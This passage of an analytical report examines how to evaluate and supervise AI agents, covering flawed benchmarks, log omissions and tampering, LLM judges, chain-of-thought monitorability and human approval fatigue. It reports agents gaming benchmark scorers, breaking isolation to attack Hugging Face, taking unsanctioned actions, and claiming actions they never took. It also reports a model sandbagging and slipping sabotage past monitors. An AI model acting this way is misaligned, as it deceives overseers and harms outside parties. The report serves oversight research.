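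Earlier that month, in a larger incident, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the messages and about 1,300 logs.

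METR concluded from the agents' messages and written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents soon found a way to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they assumed in their messages that the scorer would also check how they had reached those answers. In the attack, they were mainly looking for clues about this check, which did not exist because OpenAI's version of the benchmark graded only the answer.

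The grading would have passed an agent that submitted one of these answers and failed one that held back, along with any honest agent given an impossible task. Neither grade would have revealed an attack on another company.

An outcome test that included tasks known to be impossible could have revealed the cheating, though. Any pass on such a task must come from a shortcut or a faulty grader, so evaluators can count the passes. They would need to run the test in a sealed environment, given what agents did in July when they had no legitimate way to succeed. Even then, the count would miss agents that looked for a shortcut but didn't find or use one.

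The incident also complicates the case for process audits, because the agents might have had less reason to attack Hugging Face if they had not expected anyone to check their methods. Evaluators can't assume that the prospect of an audit will make an agent do the task properly, though this is not an argument against checking.

### Which figures are rates

The evidence ranges from rates over a defined set of runs to incidents that came to light because something had gone wrong.

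| Finding | Kind of figure | Would a better outcome test catch the error? |
|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 airline tasks flawed (Kirgis and colleagues) | Share of the tasks in one benchmark | Yes, with correct tasks and answer keys |
| Fourfold gap in giving in to customers (Kirgis and colleagues) | Selected pair of models, on 13 tasks | Mostly, with a separate count of improper payments |
| Horizon of 11.3 to over 270 hours (METR) | One model, with no published rate of cheating | Partly, once evaluators know the shortcuts |
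| Successful cheating in 0.1–4.8% of logs (Hamin and Edelman) | Rates, as lower bounds | Mostly, with the loopholes closed |
| Attempted cheating in 7.8–14.1% of runs (AISI) | Rates, as lower bounds | Not where the attempt fails |
| About half of passing fixes rejected (METR) | Rate, for three projects | Yes, with expert review of the code |
| Unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (AISI) | Rate, but in linked runs under unusual conditions | Only if it covers effects outside the task |
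| About 700 agents in an attack (METR) | Selected case | Only if it covers effects outside the task |

The 700 attackers were more than half of the 1,200 agents that communicated. This fraction cannot be used to estimate how often agents join an attack, because the 1,200 were a small part of all the agents OpenAI had launched and they recruited one another.

In ordinary tests, bad tasks and narrow grading distorted scores far more than cheating did. The successful cheating that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified raised the average score by about 0.3 percentage points, whereas the maintainers' reviews lowered it by 24. The flawed airline tasks had lowered the average pass^5 by 19 points. An evaluator with a limited budget should therefore probably check the answer key and ask an expert to judge a sample of finished work before looking for cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol is the exception, and similar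 cases may become more common as tasks get longer and fewer of them determine the result.

All of these rates come from tests, so none measures how often a company is wrong about what its deployed agent did. The rates could be higher or lower where agents have real customers, fewer permissions and no test score to maximize. An airline could better estimate its own rate by having staff check a random sample of its agent's successful bookings each month, including the charges, the messages and any contact with outside systems. By the 3/*p* rule, finding no serious problem in a sample of 300 would put the rate below about 1%.

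## Whether logs can be trusted and read correctly

An airline that has staff read 300 of its agent's bookings each month will learn little if the logs are wrong or the staff overlook the problems in them. An audit can go wrong in four ways. The log may lack an event, such as a second charge to a customer's card. Some of its entries may be false. A person, program or language model may read an accurate log and misjudge what the agent did. The reasoning the agent wrote down may not be what produced its action.

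### Missing entries

In most systems the harness writes the log, and it can unintentionally leave things out. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five harnesses on 14 coding tasks while a separate program recorded what passed between each harness and its model. One of them, the widely used SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call per turn. When the model sent three at once, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for one call, and saved a log that contained neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped replies in 19 of its 28 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

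Dai and colleagues examined 365 logs that nobody had tampered with and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. Everything in those logs was true and they read as complete, but they left out refused calls. Because those calls never ran, the omission hardly matters for establishing what the agent did, though it matters a great deal for establishing what the agent tried to do.

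Careful reading can't reveal what a log omits, as *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows with a short proof. Suppose an agent makes two authorised payments, and the log records both. In a second case, the agent also makes an unauthorised payment, which the log omits. The two logs are identical, so any rule that reads only the log must give the same verdict on both. But the claim "every payment was authorised" is true only in the first case, so a rule that never errs must answer "undecidable". The claim is easier to disprove, because one genuine payment with no authorisation is enough, provided the list of authorisations is complete.

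### Who wrote the record

Companies sometimes offer a hash chain as proof that a log is trustworthy. Each entry includes a fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so changing an entry later breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues gave a harness such a chain and then made it write false entries. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The chain verified in all 28 runs because the entries were false when they were written and nobody changed them afterward.

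Neither models nor people reliably noticed false entries in logs. Researchers altered 115 logs in one place each, for example by turning a failed test into a passed one. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs, but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals. The researchers had refined the alterations until a strong model, shown both versions side by side, could not pick out the altered one, so clumsier tampering would be easier to spot.

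A second record, written by a component that neither the agent nor its harness can influence, works much better. Dai and colleagues recorded the harness's traffic with the model and the machine's processes and files, which a harness can't avoid using. They then compared this record with the log in both directions. With all the rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. On an earlier set, it found 109 of 115 alterations but flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs until the researchers added exemptions.

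An agent's own record is weaker evidence than an independent one because whatever corrupts the action can also corrupt the record. A bug that sends a payment twice may record it once, and an agent that can edit files on its own machine may be able to edit its log. Hiding an action from an auditor with two independent records would require falsifying both in the same way.

Even two records can contain the same false result. In one experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before it reached the model, so the false result also entered the record of the model's traffic. The researchers caught the change only because the operating system had separately recorded that the test process failed. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

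### One payment in two records

This invented example adapts a case in which Zhao follows an agent's emails. A customer agrees to pay $320 for a Saturday flight. The harness sends the charge, the connection drops before a response arrives, and the harness sends the charge again. The harness logs a charge only when it succeeds. The payment processor, a separate company, records everything it receives.

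| Question | Harness's log | Processor's record |
|---|---|---|
| Was the card charged? | Once, $320 at 10:02:16 | Twice, $320 at 10:02:14 and 10:02:16 |
| Did the customer agree? | "Yes" in the chat at 10:02:09 | One approval of $320, through the customer's bank |
| What did the agent enter? | Saturday flight, zero paid bags | Amount and card only |
| What came before? | A membership lookup showing free bags | Nothing |

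An auditor with only the log would conclude that the airline charged the customer once, and a signature on the log would verify. But the processor's record shows a charge that is missing from the log. Checking the log against the processor's record is just as useful, because it would reveal a refund that was logged but never reached the processor.

The two records also differ as evidence of consent. Zhao gives little weight to a "yes" recorded only by the agent's own interface, and asks for an approval that is held elsewhere and tied to the details of the action. Here, the approval held by the bank covers only one payment of $320, so the second charge disproves the claim that customers approve every payment.

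The payment processor's record doesn't show why the agent entered zero bags, so the auditor still needs the log. If airline staff use the same merchant account, neither record proves whether the agent or a person sent the extra charge.

### Detectors that follow their rule and still mislead

Even a sound log has to be interpreted. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, the October 2026 audit of automatic detectors, tested how well they do this on two tasks where the researchers knew what had happened at every step. In the first, eight models solved arithmetic problems with a calculator, and the harness had a 15% chance of corrupting each result, usually changing it by one or two. Each model had up to 1,000 logs. In the second, five models answered 280 chemistry questions by looking up values such as molecular energies, with faults at the same rate.

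One detector labelled a run as verified if the agent repeated an earlier calculation. It agreed with a human reviewer on 67 of 81 logs, or 83%, which sounds respectable. But the reviewer found a real check in only six of those logs, so a detector that always answered "no check" would have agreed on 75. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each of the two says yes. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance gives 0. Here *p*ₒ is 0.827 and *p*ₑ is 0.758, so κ is about 0.29. Twelve of the 14 disagreements were runs that the detector wrongly credited, often because a model stuck in a loop had repeated the same call. The counts imply that only four of the 16 runs labelled as verified contained a real check.

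The reviewer had chosen the logs and could see the automatic labels. Two other people then labelled 40 random logs without seeing the automatic labels, and agreed with each other no better (κ = 0.29). The problem may therefore be partly the question, because people who read the same log don't agree on what counts as checking. But both agreed with the automatic label for whether the final answer was correct on all 40 logs.

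The same detector also missed recoveries. In one run the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model carried on with 6 without repeating the call or mentioning the error. The detector correctly applied its rule and reported no check, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the agent had trusted the tool. Among faults whose effect the researchers could determine, the share that was silently corrected ranged from 10% to 85% across the eight models.

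In chemistry, the models couldn't work out the right value themselves. They used a wrong retrieved value in 681 of 702 cases and repeated a faulty lookup in only 2 of 718. Three models that re-ran 41% to 70% of faulty calculations in arithmetic re-ran none in chemistry, even though they had the same calculator. An operator who measures checking on easy tasks will therefore overestimate how often models check when they can't work out the answer themselves, which is when checking matters most.

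### What a pooled score conceals

Suppliers often summarise a detector's accuracy as F1, which combines precision (*P*) and recall (*R*):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and both false alarms and misses lower it. Zhao reports the F1 of five rules that flag agents with more permissions than their task needs. On 1,187 configurations from six sources, the pooled F1 was 0.654, with scores for individual sources ranging from 0.411 to 0.961. These rules check configurations rather than logs, but the score of a tool that checks logs can also depend on where the data comes from.

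Even that range is misleading without a baseline, because a detector that flags everything can have a high F1 if problems are common. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the share *p* of cases that are real problems, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*).

| Source of configurations | Five rules | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|
| n8n | 0.411 | 0.154 |
| MCP | 0.644 | 0.654 |
| InjecAgent | 0.961 | 0.750 |
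| All six pooled | 0.654 | 0.601 |

The rules scored lowest on n8n, where they beat the baseline by the most. On the MCP configurations, they did slightly worse than flagging everything. The 0.961 score is also doubtful, because a rule that looked only at the order of items in the InjecAgent configurations scored 1.000. The order evidently reveals the answer in that source, which it would not do in a real deployment. Buyers should ask for a detector's score on data like their own, alongside the score for flagging everything.

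### Language models as judges of long logs

A language model can look for problems that no fixed rule describes, but its detection rate means little without its false alarm rate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk, so that most faulty runs could be compared with a matching correct run. In one kind of fault, the agent issues a refund without checking eligibility but sends the customer the same reply as in the correct run. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faults of this kind and three similar kinds. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from correct ones.

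When given every step and told to check each one, the same model flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. It was poor at checking what the agent told the customer. Of four invented promises, it flagged one every time but the other three only once in 42 cases. The logs were only about six steps long.

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on much longer runs, with a median of 121 steps. People recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar computer tasks, and the researchers swapped the instructions to create convincing failures. In one 115-step recording, the person draws a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle, then colours and exports it correctly. The researchers sorted the items by how often three other models misjudged them. On the 528 hardest items, the best judge, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of the correct runs and rejected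 90% of the incorrect ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 80.9% on these items and 92.6% on the easier ones. The researchers did not test the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra.

When judges could search the log with tools, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen 3.6 27B's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. Accuracy on short logs also doesn't always carry over to long ones. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) found that two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions did barely better than chance on long ones.

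If 50 of an airline's 1,000 runs contain a serious fault, a judge with GPT-5.5's rates on the hard items would flag 45 of them, along with about 268 good runs. The airline can correct for this when it estimates the true share of faulty runs, π. *Catching One in Five* (2026) traces the method to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

π = (*f* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*),

where *f* is the share of all runs flagged, *s* the share of faulty runs flagged, and *a* the share of good runs flagged. With *f* = 0.313, *s* = 0.90 and *a* = 0.282, this gives the correct 5%. But if the airline believes that *a* is 0.30, it gets about 2%. And for the judge that saw only the replies, *s* and *a* were equal on those faults, so no correction could rescue its figures.

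### What the agent wrote about its reasons

Many logs include a chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards its next step. It is tempting to treat this as the cause of the action, but it is another output of the model and may leave out what mattered. The silent calculator corrections are a simple example: something led the model to use 6 instead of 5, and the returned text didn't mention it. (Some suppliers withhold part of the reasoning, so it may have appeared there.)

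This evidence has become weaker with the newest models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra's monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The system card, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, defines monitorability as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past OpenAI's internal monitors.

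Astra also has more control over its reasoning text. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9% on tests of this control, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The more easily a model can shape its reasoning text, the less an auditor can infer from text that shows no sign of a problem.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The change therefore shows that Astra's written reasoning would reveal less if it misbehaved, not that it misbehaves more. Astra reportedly does some of its reasoning in internal loops. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026), several experts said they feared other companies would extend the technique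 until a model's reasoning was entirely opaque.

Messages between agents are probably better evidence than private reasoning, because agents need the messages to coordinate. METR used both to reach its conclusion about why agents attacked Hugging Face, but that conclusion is less certain than the count of messages sent.

### Training on the audited signal

OpenAI says that monitoring reveals opportunities to improve its models. How a developer uses those findings matters. It can fix the task that tempted the model, or it can penalise the model whenever the monitor raises a flag. Suppose that the reward is

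reward = task score − λ × flag,

where flag is 1 if the monitor objects, and λ sets the penalty. The model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by writing text that the monitor doesn't object to. Training will favour whichever is easier to learn.

Suppose an agent skips the eligibility check in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning flags 80 of them. After training, the monitor flags only eight in 1,000 runs. The agent may now skip the check in ten runs, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or it may still skip the check in 100 runs, with the monitor catching 8%. To tell which, the developer would need a measure not used in training, such as an independent count of refunds issued without a prior eligibility check.

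Rewarding good signals has the same drawback. A developer who rewarded the "verified" label from the calculator study could end up with a model that repeats every calculation and ignores the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored. In a 9 September revision, OpenAI stressed that this measure covers only what the model writes. Penalising written reasoning about grading or monitoring might remove it without changing the underlying behaviour.

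### Cost, privacy and auditing the auditors

Reviewers for Lù and colleagues spent 212.5 hours on 850 mismatched recordings, or 15 minutes each. At that pace, the airline's monthly sample of 300 bookings would take 75 hours, though a booking log is usually shorter than one of those recordings. Automated checking is cheaper, but it still requires computing power and storage. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls "significant compute cost". Dai and colleagues checked logs against a second record, which needed at least 1.08 times as much storage as the logs. As they stored it, the record took up 2.78 times as much.

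Keeping a second record also means keeping a second copy of what customers wrote. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields needed to decide the claim and limiting access and retention. In the email case, the mail gateway stores a fingerprint of each attachment, so an auditor can confirm, without reading the file, that the agent sent the approved one. For a payment, the amount, time, card reference and approval would usually be enough. The drawback is that nobody can later investigate a question the chosen fields don't cover.

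Agents that audit other agents also need to be audited. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) used one of the five models it scored as the only judge, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Judges also misreport the basis for their judgments. The models that read logs for Dai and colleagues overstated the share of their evidence that was supported by something other than the agent's own words by 18 to 55 percentage points.

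In *Who Does What in AI Auditing*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) gave 71 people AI assistants to help them find faults in shopping chatbots. The share of successful attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, but these auditors often accepted the assistants' assessments with little change. Practitioners interviewed for the study wanted the assistants themselves evaluated and maintained.

An operator can test how well an auditing agent reads logs by planting known faults in copies of its own logs, mixing them with the clean originals, and measuring how often the auditing agent flags the faulty copies and how often it flags the clean logs. The test should include long logs, and the operator should repeat it whenever the supplier changes the model used by either the auditing agent or the agent being audited.

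### Questions that logs can settle

Logs are good evidence of which tools the agent called, with what parameters and in what order, and what came back. These events pass through the harness in a fixed format, so a program can find them without interpreting anything. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026), a paper from an evaluation company, separates such checks from a model's opinion of the run. In its tests, some agents claimed to have updated a record but had never called the tool. Logs also help readers understand the work. The three models in *Hearsay* identified the software fault an agent was dealing with in 74% to 91% of runs when they read the log, but in at most 17% when they read only the finished code.

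Logs are poor evidence that nothing else happened, because they may omit actions. They also don't reliably show whether the agent checked a result, because readers disagree about what counts as checking. They are poor evidence of why the agent acted, too, because its stated reasons may be incomplete or shaped by training.

An operator can sometimes replace a question that depends on judgement, such as "Did the agent verify the dose?", with a more specific one that has a clear yes-or-no answer, such as "Did the agent send this drug and this dose to the dose checker before it submitted the prescription?" The dose checker's own record can confirm the answer. The second question is useful only if the operator requires that check.

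## Whether people can supervise agents, or permissions should be narrowed

A dose checker's record can prove that an agent skipped a check, but the prescription still goes out unless someone reads it in time. Many operators require an employee to approve each charge or command beforehand. The protection this offers depends on how much the employee can tell from the request and how many requests they have already reviewed.

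### What a supervisor needs

In July 2026, the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh's account of fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. The biologists and computer scientists there were building tests of whether agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could do ordinary research tasks in a way scientists would accept.

Passi and Singh argue that effective oversight has four conditions. The supervisor must know what the agent can do and how it tends to fail, and must be able to see and interpret its steps. The supervisor must also be able to direct the agent, for example by limiting its access to data or forbidding a course of action, and to intervene before errors compound by pausing, correcting or undoing its work. An employee who sees "Charge $320?" can press "no", but can't tell whether the charge is correct without knowing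 the fare and the customer's baggage allowance. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly offered ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

A supervisor can audit an agent's work afterwards, monitor it live, or set instructions and limits beforehand. The laboratory had trouble with all three.

In the auditing case, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The laboratory's method is to average each fly's speed first, then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and the agent passed. The researchers found the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. Testing the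 agent on several groups of flies would probably have exposed the shortcut too, since a single fly will rarely be so close to the average.

The lead researcher relied on a simple plot to monitor the agent, which had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (foot in the air). A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if the two lines on the plot don't rise and fall in opposition, something has gone wrong. The plot takes seconds to read, but smaller errors may not show up in it. For example, some programming languages count from zero and others from one. If the agent moves data between them carelessly, every label shifts by one video frame, and the plot still looks plausible.

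The difficulty in steering the agent was deciding how much method to put in its instructions. A minimal prompt gave only the goal, the data and the desired output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made code. The project's supervisor worried that so much help would "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt but used more computing with the maximal one. Having to spell out every step also removes much of the benefit of delegating.

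These cases show how specialists caught problems behind results that looked correct, but not how often such problems occur. The team examined most of its runs after they had finished, so the plot is better evidence about useful warning signs than about watching an agent in real time. No one varied the four conditions to see which matters most. Still, the specialists' job was to evaluate agents, and supervision is unlikely to be easier for an employee who does it on top of other work.

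People supervising agents may have too much to read. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages came to 7,230 words, or about half an hour of reading at 240 words a minute.

### Whether supervising agents wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, make a stronger claim: "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that working with agents wears down the attention and skill that people need to supervise them. (Passi co-wrote both publications, so they are not independent.)

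The argument builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which argues that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets and the less prepared they are when the machine fails. Later research found that people who only watch a system lose track of its state and struggle to take over.

The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for AI is more mixed. It includes an observational study of endoscopists who had worked with AI during colonoscopies, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. More directly relevant, developers who oversee coding agents have said they treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests.

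Mitchell and colleagues infer from this that supervising agents will weaken people's ability to supervise them. That is plausible, but the essay writers weren't supervising anything, and interviews can reveal a habit without showing that it grew worse. The paper describes no study that followed supervisors of agents for months and measured whether they came to catch fewer faults.

Mitchell and colleagues describe a "potential" feedback loop, which remains a hypothesis. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign of success and train their models on it. Tired users approve fluent, reassuring summaries more readily, so training could favour agents that produce them, which would make careful review even rarer.

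Attention can fade within an hour, whereas skill fades over months or years. The recent studies of coding agents are mostly about attention.

### How people treat approval requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. If 97% of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve the same share, so this rate doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, but they may do so because they want something different, not because the plan is dangerous.

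A better test is to plant a dangerous request. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what the testers knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Testers stopped about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

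Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in human review looking poor. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. And Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been people who click through prompts quickly, and the drop from 17% to 5% would overstate the effect of fatigue. Even at the higher rate, though, five out of six testers approved a command that they should have refused.

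People did much better in a randomized experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what it should have done. In the first sample, 34 people approved or refused each action as it came up. They refused about 60% of the 238 excessive actions and approved the other 96.

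The gap between 60% and 13.6% is probably due largely to how common the problems were. In the simulated day, more than a third of the actions were excessive. Anthropic's testers faced one dangerous command among many harmless ones while they were working on code. Real supervision is usually closer to Anthropic's test, and it gets closer still as agents improve and problems become rarer.

Surveys suggest that people review agents' actions less carefully than their finished work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance. Careful code review won't make up for careless approval,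 because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which might increase both the number of problems they hear about and the number of prompts they click through. The 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action less carefully than the rest did. These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues discarded almost two-thirds of the submissions because they were duplicates, completed too quickly, or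 otherwise unreliable.

Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close scrutiny. These developers may be more careful in general, or a list of changes may give reviewers something definite to check.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action, by watching it and stepping in. Anthropic concludes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) that users move toward this approach as they gain experience. New users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners.

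That is some evidence against the idea that experienced supervisors stop paying attention. It is weak evidence that they prevent harm, since the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply missing context or corrections (32%) and to stop an agent that was slow or excessive (17%). People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from the beginners who gave up.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. An agent that stops asking after 50 approvals may be relying on answers its user gave with little thought.

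All of these people were working with software. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on clinical decision aids as evidence that experts, too, are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. But we can't estimate how often a doctor will notice a wrong dose from results on shell commands. To measure this, a hospital needs a trial that randomly assigns doctors to receive either correct or deliberately wrong advice on the same cases and compares their decisions.

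### The arithmetic of attention

Suppose that an airline runs 20 booking agents and each takes 120 actions an hour, which makes 2,400 actions. The number of reviewers it needs is

*R* = *a* × *s* / (3,600 × *u*),

where *a* is the number of actions to review per hour, *s* is the seconds each review takes, and *u* is the share of an hour for which a person can concentrate. If a review takes 30 seconds and a reviewer can manage 45 minutes in the hour (*u* = 0.75), the airline needs 27 reviewers, more people than it has agents.

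It will be tempted to hire five people. Each action then gets five to six seconds, which is only enough time to read the amount and click.

The other option is to review fewer actions. In its February study, Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls made by its business customers' agents and had Claude classify them. Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, the airline would have about 19 of these an hour, and three reviewers could spend five minutes on each.

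| What people review | Reviews per hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 2,400 | 30 seconds | 27 |
| Every action | 2,400 | 5 seconds | 5 |
| Irreversible actions, if they are 10% | 240 | 30 seconds | 3 |
| Irreversible actions, if they are 0.8% | 19 | 5 minutes | 3 |

The 10% row is probably more realistic for an airline. Nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample came from software engineering, where an agent can usually restore a file, while a booking agent spends much of its time writing to customers. Even at 10%, three people could properly do work that would otherwise require 27.

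The saving depends on sorting the actions correctly. If the airline's rule misclassifies one in 20 irreversible actions as reversible, 12 an hour go through unseen in the 10% case. Someone also still has to find the reversible errors, because a refundable charge is harmless only if the customer or an auditor notices it.

Selective review also doesn't prevent boredom. In the 0.8% case, if one irreversible action in 500 is wrong, the three reviewers together will see a wrong one about every 26 hours. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the real requests to test whether reviewers catch them, as airports do with baggage screeners. They also suggest breaks, rotation, and asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers this way is workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse it.

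### The case for withholding the permission

If supervision is this unreliable, an operator can withhold the permission from the agent. Where neither the test results nor the supervision is good enough for an action, the agent drafts it for a person to carry out, or the action is not taken at all.

The case for narrowing permissions is that human reviewers may miss many of an agent's errors. In the earlier prescription example, 20 of 1,000 renewals were wrong, and a doctor who caught 90% of them let two through. A reviewer who caught only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, would let about 17 through. Doctors may do far better than that, but a practice can't know unless it measures how many errors its own doctors catch. If the agent can't submit prescriptions, it won't submit a wrong one even when a tired doctor misses the error.

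Withholding a permission also protects against failures that nobody foresaw. It blocks the action equally well whether the agent misread a record, followed a malicious instruction or tried to deceive its supervisor, whereas a reviewer has to recognise that the request is wrong.

Some systems run too fast for anyone to supervise live. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) give the example of a car's fuel injection, whose limits engineers fix beforehand. They also argue that a person may have time to review a code change in a complex system but often can't tell what it will do. Requiring that person's approval therefore provides little oversight. Passi and Singh add that the person may then take the blame for a failure that other people's choices had made likely.

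Finally, granting a permission too early is the worse mistake because it may cause harm that nobody can undo. An operator who waits too long loses some time and money but can still grant the permission later.

In 2025, Mitchell and colleagues extended this reasoning to argue that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, because risk grows with autonomy. Manheim and Homewood cite the argument when discussing systems with an open-ended scope of action. Engineers can write limits for a fuel pump because they know what it does and what it connects to. Nobody can list in advance everything an unconstrained general agent might do, so engineers cannot write limits that cover all of it.

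That is a good argument against an agent with no boundaries, at least until someone finds a way to guarantee its behaviour. It doesn't settle ordinary cases, because risk can rise with autonomy and still be acceptable at some levels. An agent that may renew ten named drugs for stable patients is far from fully autonomous, and the practice still has to compare the harm with the benefit to decide about it.

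### What narrow permissions cost

Letting agents act with fewer approvals can have a large benefit, because people who must repeat or approve everything an agent does still do most of the work. Anthropic reports that among its team and enterprise customers, developers who let an automated check replace most approvals complete about 25% more code changes than others. Those developers chose the setting, so they may have been more productive already, and more changes don't necessarily mean better software. The true gain could be much smaller, but it is unlikely to be zero, since waiting for approval takes time.

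Tight controls also lead users to work around them. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned off prompts, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had allowed everything in advance to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the files.

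But these people were avoiding prompts, and withholding a permission doesn't create any, since an agent that can't delete files won't ask to delete them. The reports are therefore better evidence against frequent prompts than against narrow permissions. Narrow permissions can still block something people need every day. Employees may then turn to another tool that nobody supervises, as Gartner warned about heavy controls on simple agents.

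A result from the simulated day is harder to reconcile with the case for narrow permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, one group wrote four rules beforehand about what the agent could do. Their rules and decisions together stopped 25 percentage points less overreach than action-by-action approval did. This group had only 16 people in the first sample, and the 95% interval runs from 10 to 40 points. Salerno and colleagues, who summarise the full experiment with 113 participants, report a difference in the same direction.

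The quality of limits set beforehand therefore depends on who sets them. People who write rules in a few minutes, for situations they haven't met yet, seem to make them too loose. This supports having someone who knows the task and how it can fail write the limits and test them on past cases before the agent starts. The experiment didn't include limits written by experts, so it doesn't show that they would work better than approval.

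Developers seem to want limits on agents, as long as the agents can act freely within them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant an agent more autonomy, in more than half of the responses they asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. For example, an airline might let its agent search, compare and draft without approval, require approval for charges and messages, and give it no access to loyalty accounts. Its reviewers would see fewer requests and could spend longer on each.

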